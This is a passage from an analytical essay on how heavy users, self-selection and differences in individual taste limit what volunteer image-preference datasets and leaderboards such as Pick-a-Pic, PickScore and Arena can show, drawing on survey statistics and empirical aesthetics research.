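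These estimates assume that each ID belongs to a different person. Only the person who wrote the prompt should have seen each pair, yet *PAL* counts 12,487 pairs in the training data with labels from different users. Those users agreed on 94.4% of these pairs, and on all 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test data. *PAL* interprets this as a sign that the raters had similar tastes and attributes it to strict instructions, but the app only asked people which image they preferred.

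It is hard to believe that independent people would agree perfectly on 2,714 pairs. Duplicate records or people with more than one account could explain it. The ban on running several copies of the app at once wouldn't prevent someone from using two accounts on different days. If second accounts are the explanation, the effective number of raters is even lower.

### What another choice from the same person is worth

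A person's thousandth choice usually adds less information about a population's taste than a stranger's first choice. Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If every rater makes $m$ comparisons, it is

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the within-rater correlation, which measures how much more alike two choices by the same person are than two choices by different people. Suppose developers want to know how often people choose the glossier of two images. With $m$ at 133 and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.05, the design effect is 7.6. Pick-a-Pic's 583,747 comparisons would then be as informative on this question as about 77,000 comparisons, each made by a different person.

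Even a correlation of 0.05 describes a noticeable spread of tastes. If people choose the glossy image half the time on average, this correlation means individual rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so many people would choose it between 39% and 61% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the correlation in Pick-a-Pic is above zero. *Personalize at Test Time* predicted users' held-out choices 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurately with personal weights than with weights shared by everyone. But part of that gain may instead come from images that appear in both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, which can happen because a winning image stays on for the next comparison.

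The formula above also assumes that raters are equally active. When they aren't, $m$ should be $N/R$, the total number of comparisons divided by the effective number of raters. The next table applies this to three datasets, again with a correlation of 0.05. It includes HPD v2, which paid contractors labeled, for contrast.

| Dataset | Raters | Recorded judgments | Effective raters, at most | Worth in independent judgments, at most |
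|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulacra | 294 | 176,000 | 65 | 1,300 |
| Pick-a-Pic v1, training | 4,375 | 583,747 | 1,070 or 1,830 | 20,600 or 34,600 |
| HPD v2, training | 50 | 645,090 | 50 | 1,000 |

By this measure, the paid dataset is the most concentrated of the three. Its 50 labelers may have shared the work evenly, but each made enough judgments to count as a heavy user in Pick-a-Pic. Concentration arises whenever a team collects many judgments from few people, whether they are hired labelers or enthusiastic volunteers.

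The loss matters most when preferences are nearly even. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates how many judgments a study needs to have a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one generator to another. If the true split is 56 to 44, it needs about 731. Lee presents such figures as best cases because dependence between judgments "can only reduce effective sample size", which is true when the correlation is positive, as it is when it comes from individual tastes. With a design effect of 7.6, the study would need about 5,600 judgments. Lee finds that 14.2% of the match-ups in Pick-a-Pic are within ten points of an even split.

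The design effect varies within a dataset because $\rho$ depends on what people are judging. Nearly everyone prefers a hand with five fingers to one with seven, so a heavy user's thousand choices count as almost a thousand independent judgments about malformed hands. The same choices mostly repeat one person's opinion when the question is whether portraits should look airbrushed. A reward model trained on concentrated data could therefore be reliable about defects and much less reliable about style.

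### Equal prompts, unequal people

The weights that Kirstain and colleagues used to train PickScore adjust for repeated prompts, not for heavy users. They enter the average of the loss over each batch of 128 examples. If prompt $p$ has $n_p$ comparisons, each one gets a weight proportional to $1/n_p$, and together they add up to

$$n_p \times \frac{1}{n_p} = 1$$

The weighting gives every prompt about the same influence, however long people spent on it. Prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 34.9% of the comparisons but 4.7% of the weight.

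Weighting each comparison by one over the number of comparisons for its prompt can give equally active users very different influence. Suppose two users each make 100 comparisons. The first writes 20 prompts and makes five comparisons for each, so each comparison has a weight of 1/5 and the user's total weight is 20. The second makes all 100 comparisons on one prompt, so each has a weight of 1/100 and the total is 1. The first user therefore has 20 times the influence of the second.

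If nobody else typed the same prompts, a user's total weight equals the number of prompts they wrote. The method limits the influence of people who made many comparisons for one prompt, but not of people who wrote many prompts. The average user wrote about nine prompts, so someone who wrote 500 would have more than 50 times the average influence, even with only one comparison for each.

The test set weights users far more equally. Kirstain and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts written by 1,000 different users, split them randomly into validation and test sets of 500 each, and kept one comparison per prompt. PickScore's accuracy on the test set is therefore an average over people. This is mildly reassuring, because a model trained largely on the heaviest users' prompts should have done worse if most other users rejected their tastes.

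However, the test doesn't show how well the model predicts the choices of new people. The training data exclude the test prompts but may include other prompts by the same users. *PAL* reports that 468 users appear in both the training and test data. Heavy users may also have been more likely to be among the 1,000, since they wrote more of the prompts that the team could draw.

Later papers don't always use the 500 comparisons. The dataset card by Kirstain and colleagues also offers a full test split of 14,073 comparisons, in which a prompt can appear many times. The test data that *PAL* took from the second version contain 18,391 comparisons without ties, and 58% of them overlap with the first version's training and validation data. PickScore, which was trained on the first version, was right on 74.2% of the overlapping comparisons and 68.0% of the rest. So an accuracy figure for "the Pick-a-Pic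 test set" may be based on one comparison per person or on many from the active users, and it may include examples from the model's training or validation data.

### Ways to limit heavy users

Developers can reduce the influence of heavy users without knowing anything about them except their IDs. The crudest method is to cap the number of comparisons from each person, during collection or afterwards. A fixed cap gives some protection. In the first version of HPD, for example, the maximum of 267 choices per user guarantees that the effective number of raters is at least 94. A cap that developers keep raising, like Pick-a-Pic's, gives much less protection.

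A second method is to give every user the same total weight. If a user made $n$ comparisons, each comparison gets a weight of $1/n$. Square-root weights are a compromise. Each comparison gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the user's total weight is $\sqrt{n}$, and a user with 100 times as many comparisons as another has ten times the influence.

All of these methods use some of the data less than fully, which adds noise. If $w_j$ is the weight of comparison $j$, the weighted data contain as much information as

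$$C = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

equally weighted comparisons, leaving aside any similarity between one person's choices. To include that similarity, let $R$ be the effective number of raters after weighting. The number of independent choices that the data are worth is then

$$\frac{1}{\rho/R + (1-\rho)/C}$$

Suppose ten of a dataset's 100 users made 1,000 comparisons each and the other 90 made ten each. The last three columns of the table show how informative the data are at three levels of within-rater correlation.

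| Method | Weight of the ten heavy users | Effective raters | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every comparison equally | 92% | 12 | 10,900 | 1,070 | 230 |
| Keep at most 100 per user | 53% | 33 | 1,900 | 1,220 | 500 |
| Square-root weights | 53% | 33 | 3,610 | 1,740 | 560 |
| Equal weight per user | 10% | 100 | 1,110 | 1,010 | 740 |

The best way to weight users depends on how much their tastes differ, so it may not be the same for defects as for style. If tastes don't differ at all, giving each user equal weight wastes about 90% of the information. At a correlation of 0.01, square-root weights do best. At 0.05, equal weight per user is the least noisy option, and counting every comparison equally is by far the noisiest.

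In the table, the cap and the square-root weights give the heavy users the same total influence, but the cap discards 9,000 comparisons, while the weights use all of them. A developer who already has the data would do better to give heavy users' comparisons less weight than to delete some of them. A cap makes more sense during collection, when it might free money or server time for other raters.

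Giving every user equal weight is also risky, because one careless click from a curious visitor can count as much as 1,000 careful choices by someone else. A developer could require a minimum number of comparisons, but that would exclude people who lost interest quickly, whose tastes may well differ from those of people who stayed.

### The case for heavy users

Heavy users may be better at the task, which would be a reason not to reduce their influence. Lorince and colleagues found greater expertise among the most prolific taggers on several measures, including agreement with the consensus on how to tag an item. Agreement with the consensus is weak evidence of skill, because the group they define as prolific supplied half of all the tags that form it. They also cite an earlier study of a large tagging system, which found that most of the heaviest contributors were spammers. Activity alone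 doesn't establish quality, so a developer who wants to favor practiced raters should check their consistency directly, for example by showing them some pairs twice.

Heavy users may also agree with everyone else on most things. On all three tagging sites, prolific and ordinary taggers shared a core of common tags. They differed more in their rare tags, and on Last.fm the prolific taggers were more likely to label obscure music. Tagging a song isn't the same as preferring an image, but a similar pattern in image preferences would be consistent with PickScore's respectable accuracy on a test that counts each user once. Heavy users would then have the most influence on unusual styles and subjects, where there are few other choices to outweigh theirs.

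A third argument is that heavy users are the product's real customers. A company that wants to satisfy the average request rather than the average person should count someone who makes 100 requests a week 100 times as much as someone who makes one. That is a legitimate target, but the number of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic is a poor measure of how many requests a person made. Someone who was hard to please could produce dozens of comparisons from one request, while someone who liked the first image might produce one. PickScore's prompt weights come closer to counting requests. Even so, the most frequent visitors to a free research app in 2023 aren't necessarily the most frequent users of a commercial generator.

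Heavy users are essential for learning how individuals differ. *Personalize at Test Time* needed 50 pairs per person for testing, plus more to fit that person's weights. In simulations, *PAL* found that modeling different tastes can make predictions worse when there are too few choices from each person. A dataset with one comparison from each of 583,747 people would have the highest possible effective number of raters, but it couldn't show whether any of them would choose similarly again.

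## Why do more votes not make up for self-selection?

A dataset with one choice from each of half a million people could still misrepresent public taste if people with one kind of taste were more likely to take part. Neither limiting heavy users nor collecting more votes removes this selection on taste.

More votes make a ranking more reliable in one sense, because they reduce random error. They make it more representative only if the new voters' tastes offset the bias among the earlier ones. Many people expect more votes to do both. According to the *FAQ* for Arena, a well-known set of AI leaderboards, the more visitors vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes."

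### Three factors behind the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into three factors. Suppose the question is what share of a population prefers a glossy fantasy style. Let $Y$ be 1 for each person who prefers it and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of $Y$ is the share. If a fraction $f$ of the population takes part, then

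$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The first factor, $r$, is the correlation between taking part and $Y$ across the whole population, including people who did not take part. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if people who like the glossy style are more likely to join, and it averages zero if participants are chosen at random.

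The second factor depends on the fraction of the population that takes part, not on the number of participants, and reaches zero only when everyone takes part. The third, $\sigma_Y$, is the standard deviation of the answers. It is 0.5 when the population is evenly split, 0.14 when 98% agree, and 0 when everyone agrees, in which case a single volunteer would give the right answer.

To derive the formula, let $J$ be 1 for people who take part and 0 for the rest, so its average is $f$. The sample average is the population average of $J \times Y$, divided by $f$. Subtracting the population average of $Y$ leaves the covariance of $J$ and $Y$, divided by $f$. That covariance equals $r \times \sqrt{f(1-f)} \times \sigma_Y$, and dividing by $f$ gives the formula. The derivation holds however people came to join, but it assumes the recorded answers are true.

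To see what a biased sample is worth, we can ask how many randomly drawn people would give an error of the same typical size. In a large population, the average squared error of a random sample of $n_{\text{eff}}$ people is about $\sigma_Y^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{r^2}$$

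This isn't the same as the effective number of raters, which can be high even if all the raters share an unusual taste.

Meng applies the formula to records covering half of all eligible US voters, or about 115 million people. With a correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, an estimate from those records is no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400 people.

### How 6,394 volunteers can be worth four people

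Suppose half of a population of 100 million prefers the glossy style, and those people are three times as likely as the rest to join a rating project. The project attracts 6,394 volunteers, as many as Pick-a-Pic. About 4,796 of them prefer the glossy style, which is 75% of the sample compared with 50% of the population.

The fraction taking part is 0.000064, so the second factor is about 125. With $\sigma_Y$ at 0.5, an error of 0.25 requires a correlation of

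$$r = \frac{0.25}{125 \times 0.5} \approx 0.004$$

The effective sample size is therefore about four. A random sample of 400 people, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, would be far more accurate than the 6,394 volunteers.

People who like the glossy style were about three times as likely to take part as the others (one in 10,400 compared with one in 31,300), but the correlation is only 0.004 because almost nobody in either group joined. When participation is this rare, it can't correlate strongly with any common trait. Even if every volunteer liked the glossy style, the correlation would be only 0.008.

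Now suppose the organizers recruit ten times as many volunteers in the same way. If a share $p$ of the population likes the style and those people are $k$ times as likely to join, their expected share of the sample is

$$\frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ at one half and $k$ at 3, this is 75% for any number of volunteers. Increasing the number to 63,940 lowers the second factor from 125 to 40 but raises the correlation from 0.004 to 0.0126, so the error is still 25 points. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.3, so the organizers would become more certain of an equally wrong answer.

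The sample would still show 75% at 66.7 million volunteers, when everyone who likes the glossy style has joined, along with a third of the others. Only after that would more recruits start to reduce the error, because all of them would dislike the style.

Milder self-selection biases the result less, as the next table shows for the same evenly split population. Apart from random error, which the table leaves out, the figures hold for both 6,394 and 63,940 volunteers.

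| How much likelier fans of the style are to join | Share in the sample | Error | Worth in randomly drawn people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75% | 25 points | 4 |
| 2 times | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 9 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 10 points | 25 |
| 1.1 times | 52.4% | 2.4 points | 441 |

A volunteer sample with only slight selection is still useful, then, but anyone who counts the volunteers will overestimate how much it can show.

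### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers can rarely check a large volunteer survey against the truth, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared official counts with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

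| Survey | How it reached people | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to sampled households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Online panel recruited by mail from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The largest survey was the least accurate, and by April its effective sample size for estimating the national vaccination rate was below 10. Both large surveys were less open than Pick-a-Pic because they invited random samples from their lists, but the people they invited could ignore the invitation.

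The confidence intervals were misleading because they were centered on an estimate that was too high and their width reflected only random sampling error. With 250,000 responses, the Facebook survey's 95% margin of error comes to about 0.2 percentage points, even after allowing for the extra noise from weighting. Its actual error in May was more than 80 times as large. The small Axios–Ipsos survey had the widest intervals, and they contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

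Part of the error in the Facebook survey came from underrepresenting adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey's weights didn't account for education, and this group was still underrepresented by nearly 20 points after weighting. But the Household Pulse survey did weight by education and race, and it still missed the official figure by more than ten points. Smaller surveys weren't always accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

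The same thing happened in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that a typical week of the Indian Facebook survey had 25,000 responses but an effective sample size of two. A telephone survey with about 2,700 responses had an effective sample size of nine. It was off by 16 points even though it used probability sampling, so a sound sampling design doesn't guarantee a representative sample.

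The Facebook survey's operators objected to an early version of the analysis by Bradley and colleagues. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say that the tiny effective sample size applies only to a population average. Their survey was meant for spotting trends and comparing places. In late March 2021, when it was close to its worst at ranking the states by vaccination rate, it still ranked them about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have.

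Yang and colleagues found something similar for changes over time. The survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113 for the weekly change in US vaccination, compared with 15 for the vaccination rate itself. If a survey overestimates the rate by a similar amount two weeks in a row, subtracting one week from the other removes most of the error. Some error remained, though. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination rose over the whole period.

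Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that errors unrelated to who took part can affect the calculated correlation. In their example, an intimidating interviewer visits a perfectly random sample and gets everyone to claim to be vaccinated, so the formula would indicate strong selection even though there was none. The Axios–Ipsos question was worded differently from the other two, so wording may explain part of the gap between the surveys.

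### How art communities could select on taste

Kirstain and colleagues present users' "genuine interest in generating images" as a strength of Pick-a-Pic. That interest is a good reason to trust that the users cared about their choices, but it also makes them different from the public. People who dislike the look of generated images have little reason to develop that interest.

Selection could happen at several points. A person who enjoys dramatic lighting and flawless skin is more likely to join a Discord server where others post such pictures. Once there, they may be more likely to try a new image generator that someone mentions. After trying it, they may be more likely to like the results and keep clicking, and their extra votes would add to the bias from who joins. These effects multiply, so if fans of the glossy style are 44% more likely than others to pass each of three steps, they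 are about three times as likely to end up in the data, as in the worked case.

The argument doesn't establish which way the data lean. Enthusiasts who have seen thousands of glossy portraits may be tired of them. Others may come for the technology and have ordinary tastes in pictures, so their enthusiasm would hardly affect the results. The correlation also has to be worked out separately for each question. If 98% of people prefer a normal hand to a malformed one, and they are three times as likely as the others to take part, their share of the sample rises only to 99.3%.

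The correlation also depends on the target population. For the same volunteers, it could be small if the target is users of image generators and large if the target is all adults.

### What the error bars on a leaderboard cover

LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026), an earlier version of Arena's image leaderboard, had 4,127,056 votes on 38 models in January. One model with 5,778 votes had a confidence interval of ±8 points, and another with 704,639 votes had one of ±3. Arena also gives each model a rank spread, which is the range of ranks consistent with the models' confidence intervals. These intervals narrow as votes accumulate, as they did for the vaccination surveys, but they don't show whether the voters resemble people who didn't vote.

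Companies rely on these ranks. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) introduced a new generator mainly by its leaderboard rank and said the result "firmly establishes MAI-Image ahead" of models from three competitors.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's defense works for a leaderboard, which is a ranking, if selection helps every generator about equally. But selection on taste favors the generators whose style the voters like. Suppose fans of the glossy style choose generator A over generator B 60% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 30% of the time. If fans make up half the population, A would get 45% of the population's votes and lose. But if three-quarters of the people who actually vote are fans, A gets 52.5% and ranks first.

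The smaller the lead, the less self-selection it takes to create a false leader. In the art category of the text-to-image leaderboard, Arena (2026) listed GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first on November 29, four points ahead of the next model, with 953,510 votes cast across 88 models. On the standard Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, a four-point lead means winning 50.6% of head-to-head votes. Suppose the two models are actually tied, with half the population choosing the first 60% of the time and the other half choosing it 40% of the time. The first model would gain a four-point lead if the half that favors it were 12% more likely to vote than the other half.

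Larger leads are harder to attribute to self-selection. In the Rapidata study by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, the preference scores imply that Flux.1 beats DALL-E 3 in 55.3% of votes. With the same 60–40 split in tastes, fans of Flux.1 would have to be 3.2 times as likely to vote for selection alone to produce that result. Such a large difference is hard to believe among people who happened to see a question in a mobile app. The recruitment channel therefore adds more to the result's credibility than the two million votes do.

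### Accurate about the volunteers

Self-selection can bias a reward model much as it biases a survey average. Training fits the gap between two images' scores to the share of raters who pick each one. If the public is evenly split between a glossy image and a plain one, the gap should be zero. If three-quarters of the volunteers choose the glossy image, the fitted gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.1. More volunteers with the same tastes would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to zero.

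Testing the model on held-out choices by the same kind of volunteers wouldn't reveal the problem. On pairs like this one, a model that always picks the glossy image would match the volunteers' choices 75% of the time and the public's 50% of the time. If every choice were independent, the 75% figure would have a margin of error of only 0.7 percentage points in a test with 14,073 comparisons, the number in Pick-a-Pic's full test split.

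Published error bars may cover even less. Kirstain and colleagues give PickScore's accuracy as 70.5 ± 0.142%, where the ±0.142 describes how much the results varied across three training runs with different random starting points. The random selection of 500 comparisons for the test set adds an uncertainty of about four points either way. Neither figure covers the difference between people who answered the team's posts and people who never saw them or weren't interested.

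### Nobody has measured the correlation

The formula gives the size of the error only if the correlation is known. Meng explains that researchers can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part and there is nobody to compare them with. Researchers could calculate it for vaccination because they had official counts, and Meng could do so for the 2016 US election because the votes were counted. There is no such count for image preferences, such as how many people prefer glossy portraits, so researchers can't calculate the correlation for them this way.

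Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for image preferences, so the threefold selection in the worked case is an assumption. The real figure could be 1.1, or it could vary so much between questions that no single number describes a dataset. The gap extends to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions. Some leaderboards adjust for who votes. *HUMAINE* weights its results to match a target population, but weighting can correct only for traits that the organizers record.

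A smaller but better-drawn reference sample could provide the missing comparison. Researchers would choose a target population, such as adults in one country, and draw people at random from a list that covers nearly all of them, like a list of postal addresses. They would follow up with people who don't answer and lend a device to those without internet access, as the panel behind the Axios–Ipsos survey does. Participants would compare pairs of images that differ mainly in style, for prompts that none of them wrote.

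The researchers would also have to recruit new volunteers through the old channels, such as Discord and Reddit, show them the same pairs, and ask them the same question. Comparing the reference sample with Pick-a-Pic's existing records would mix the effect of selection with the effects of other differences, since the original users judged images for their own prompts.

A reference sample of about 400 people would be enough to reveal a 25-point gap like the one in the worked case. For a 2.4-point gap, the sample would need about 1,700 people just to bring its margin of error down to the size of the gap. Many people would still decline to take part, and those who find generated images ugly might decline more often. Researchers could check for this by inviting people to a general survey, without mentioning AI images, and asking everyone how often they use an image generator.

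## How much do tastes in images differ between groups and between individuals?

A skewed sample misrepresents the public's tastes only where people disagree. If everyone preferred the same image in every pair, a few thousand Discord users would give the same answers as the whole public. Where people do disagree, demographic weights can correct for differences between demographic groups but not for differences within them.

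The variance of people's answers splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance of the group averages}$$

Suppose half of all adults like a glossy style, including 60% of men and 40% of women. If liking it is coded as 1 and not liking it as 0, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between the two group averages is 0.01. Gender therefore accounts for 4% of the variance, even though a 20-point gap looks large.

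Suppose that people who like the style are three times as likely as others to volunteer, whatever their gender. Then 75% of the volunteers like it, including 82% of the men and 67% of the women. Giving men and women equal weight lowers the estimate from 75% to 74%, which is still 24 points too high. Weighting by gender works much better if men are three times as likely as women to volunteer and taste doesn't affect who volunteers. Then 55% of the volunteers like the style, and weighting corrects the estimate to 50%.

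### Shared and private taste

Psychologists measure agreement about beauty by splitting the variance in people's ratings into shared taste, which makes some images more popular than others on average, and private taste, which is one person's lasting departure from that average. Johannes Hönekopp introduced this method for faces in 2006 and found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of facial attractiveness.

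In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks. Their raters were 95 women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students in Vienna. The researchers told about half the women to follow their own taste and the rest to guess what people in general would like. Everyone rated all the images on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later.

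The second session is what makes the split possible. If a woman gives a painting a 6 when most others give it a 3, she may like it or she may have been in a good mood. If she gives it a 6 again a week later, taste is the better explanation. Leaving out small differences between the sessions, each rating is a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{average} + \text{image} + \text{person} + (\text{person} \times \text{image}) + \text{noise}$$

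The image term captures how popular an image is with everyone. The person term captures how generous a rater is overall, and the combined term captures how much more or less a rater likes this image than the other terms predict. If $V_S$ is the variance of the image term and $V_{J \times S}$ the variance of the combined term, private taste's share is

$$b = \frac{V_{J \times S}}{V_{J \times S} + V_S}$$

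The table shows the results for the women who followed their own taste.

| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Person × image (private taste) | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Person (generosity) | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Private share, $b$ | 74% | 36% |

A second version of the index counts generosity (a rater's tendency to give high ratings) as private taste, which raises the shares to 79% and 44%. The version in the table is the better guide for image comparisons, because a generous rater adds about the same amount to both images in a pair, which doesn't affect which one wins.

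These women were close in age and mostly studying the same subject, yet their ratings of abstract art still depended mostly on private taste. Differences in gender, age or education can hardly explain that. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a twin study with a similar result for faces. Even identical twins disagreed, and the researchers attributed most differences of opinion to experiences unique to each person. Demographic weights would treat most pairs of identical twins as interchangeable, since they have the same age and usually a similar upbringing.

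How much people's tastes agree depends on what they are looking at. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks. Participants rated the images and, in another task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorites on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). In both tasks they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings or art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) puts the agreement at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These figures seem to be correlations rather than shares of matching choices, so 8% means that one person's taste in art barely predicts another's.

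In the institute's summary, Vessel suggests that people agree in their tastes for faces and landscapes because judgments about them affect daily life. Chamberlain adds that shared taste may come from having seen the same things rather than from the images themselves. One study she cites found that adults and four-year-olds both looked spontaneously at symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. Members of an AI art community could likewise agree because they see the same kind of picture every day, and people outside the community might then not share their taste.

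### Stable averages, divided raters

An average rating can be very stable even when individual raters disagree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* analyzes beauty ratings for OASIS, a standard set of photographs that psychologists use. Average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only 0.40 on average.

A standard formula explains the gap. If the average correlation between two raters is $r$, the reliability of an average over $n$ raters is

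$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

In the study by Leder and colleagues, the correlation between individual women for abstract art was about 0.2, and each group had about 48 women. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.92, matching the reported value. Another 48 women like them would produce nearly the same ranking of the paintings, although any two of them would agree only slightly.

For image preference datasets, it helps to convert these correlations into choices. If ratings follow a bell curve, two people pick the same image from a random pair with probability

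$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

That comes to about 56% for the abstract artworks and 66% to 70% for the faces, compared with 50% by chance. The average agreement in HPD v2, 59.9%, falls between them, but its labelers also judged how well images fit their prompts and had passed a test that favors agreement.

Some hired raters have to consider other people's taste as well as their own. The HPD v2 guide, for example, asks for "universal" as well as personal appeal. The results from the women who guessed what others like show how well people can do this. Their private share was 27% for faces and 68% for art, compared with 36% and 74% among the women who followed their own taste. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for art. So people have a good idea of which faces others find attractive but a much poorer idea of which abstract paintings others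 like. Asking a small team to judge universal appeal is therefore a weak substitute for asking a wider range of people, at least for questions of style.

### What do age, gender and education predict?

Two datasets of image ratings record enough about their raters to test for demographic differences. PARA contains 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people, and LAPIS contains 11,723 artworks rated by 578 people, with about 25 ratings per image in both. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of one group at a time, such as everyone aged 18 to 21, with those of all the other raters.

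The earth mover's distance between two groups is how far scores would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one group's distribution into the other's. By this measure, gender made the least difference in both PARA, a dataset of photographs, and LAPIS, a dataset of artworks. Education and experience with photography or art made more difference, as did age for artworks. The largest distances were about 0.8 for photographs and 1.2 for artworks. On another measure, where lower values mean a clearer separation between groups, the values were 0.46 for education and 0.68 for gender in PARA, and 0.42 for education and 0.77 for gender in LAPIS.

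Chen and colleagues conclude that education is the main demographic influence on aesthetic judgments, but their method may exaggerate that influence because a difference in scores isn't necessarily a difference in preferences. A group that scores every picture one point lower than everyone else does would be at a distance of 1 from them, yet would choose the same winner in every pair.

Small groups are another problem. People with only primary education supplied 0.9% of the LAPIS data and people with doctorates 1.5%, so each group averages less than half a rating per artwork. When such a group has a score for an image, the score usually comes from one person. Some of the art-related traits that seem to separate raters well divide them just as unevenly. One has only 2 high scorers for every 100 low scorers. Gender, which appears to matter least, has only two categories and largely avoids this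 problem.

The same doubt applies to the tests of prediction. Models trained on one set of raters predicted the average scores of held-out groups with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 for photographs and from 0.29 to 0.75 for artworks. They did worst on the groups whose scores differed most from the training group's. Those groups may have distinctive tastes, but averages of only a few ratings are also harder to predict. When a model was given only the photograph, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average over all raters and at 0.57 with individual ratings. A group with one rating per image would therefore look hard to predict even if its members had ordinary tastes.

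Giving a model information about the rater can greatly improve its predictions. The best such model correlated at 0.74 with individual ratings of photographs and at 0.71 with individual ratings of artworks, compared with 0.38 for the image-only model on artworks. However, these models were trained on individual ratings by the same people who appeared in the test. Their inputs included age, gender and education, along with personality scores in PARA and answers about art interest and knowledge in LAPIS. Together, these details probably identify many raters almost uniquely, so the model could learn each person's taste without learning much about any group.

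For people whose ratings were not in the training data, the models' predictions correlated with individual ratings at 0.45 to 0.59 for photographs and 0.11 to 0.57 for artworks. This is a hard test of demographics, because a model trained only on women can't learn how men's ratings differ. Still, these results give no evidence that age, gender and education can replace a record of what a person likes. Nationality remains an open question, because Chen and colleagues don't include it in their comparison of traits, although LAPIS raters come from 44 countries.

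For volunteer datasets, experience is more relevant than gender. Experts in photography and art were among the groups whose scores for photographs differed most from everyone else's. Experience is also closer to enthusiasm for AI images than any standard demographic variable is, but the builders of the volunteer datasets didn't record experience. Even if a developer could find out the ages and genders of Pick-a-Pic's users, weighting by them might not correct for differences in experience.

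### Local knowledge and local taste

Some preferences vary between cultures. Western participants tend to prefer blues and more saturated colors, according to Chamberlain. One theory holds that people like colors that remind them of things they like, such as clear skies. It predicted color preferences very well in the original research but failed for the Himba people of Namibia. Where people prefer an object to be placed in a frame also depends partly on the direction they read. A reward model that learned to favor saturated blue skies from Western users could therefore mispredict what people elsewhere prefer.

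*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed test of generated images across countries, though it concerns culture in a broader sense. It collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images from four generators. The 983 prompts describe greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Three people from the country described in the prompt rated each image, and each country had at least 25 raters. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and, except in the Chinese group, lived there at the time.

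Raters judged whether each image showed what the prompt mentioned and what a local person would expect even if the prompt didn't mention it. For instance, a prompt for a Hindu wedding needn't mention a sacred fire or a priest, but an image without them looks wrong to people who know the ceremony. Raters gave less than full marks for prompt match 44% of the time, and about half of those ratings, or roughly one in five overall, involved a missing element that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

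The kind of complaint differed between countries. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments concerned things the prompt had asked for. In Japan and Iran, only about one-third did, and most were about missing rituals, clothing or settings. This looks more like a failure of the generators to depict those countries accurately than a difference in taste. A rater from Poland might be satisfied with the Hindu wedding picture because they wouldn't notice that the fire was missing.

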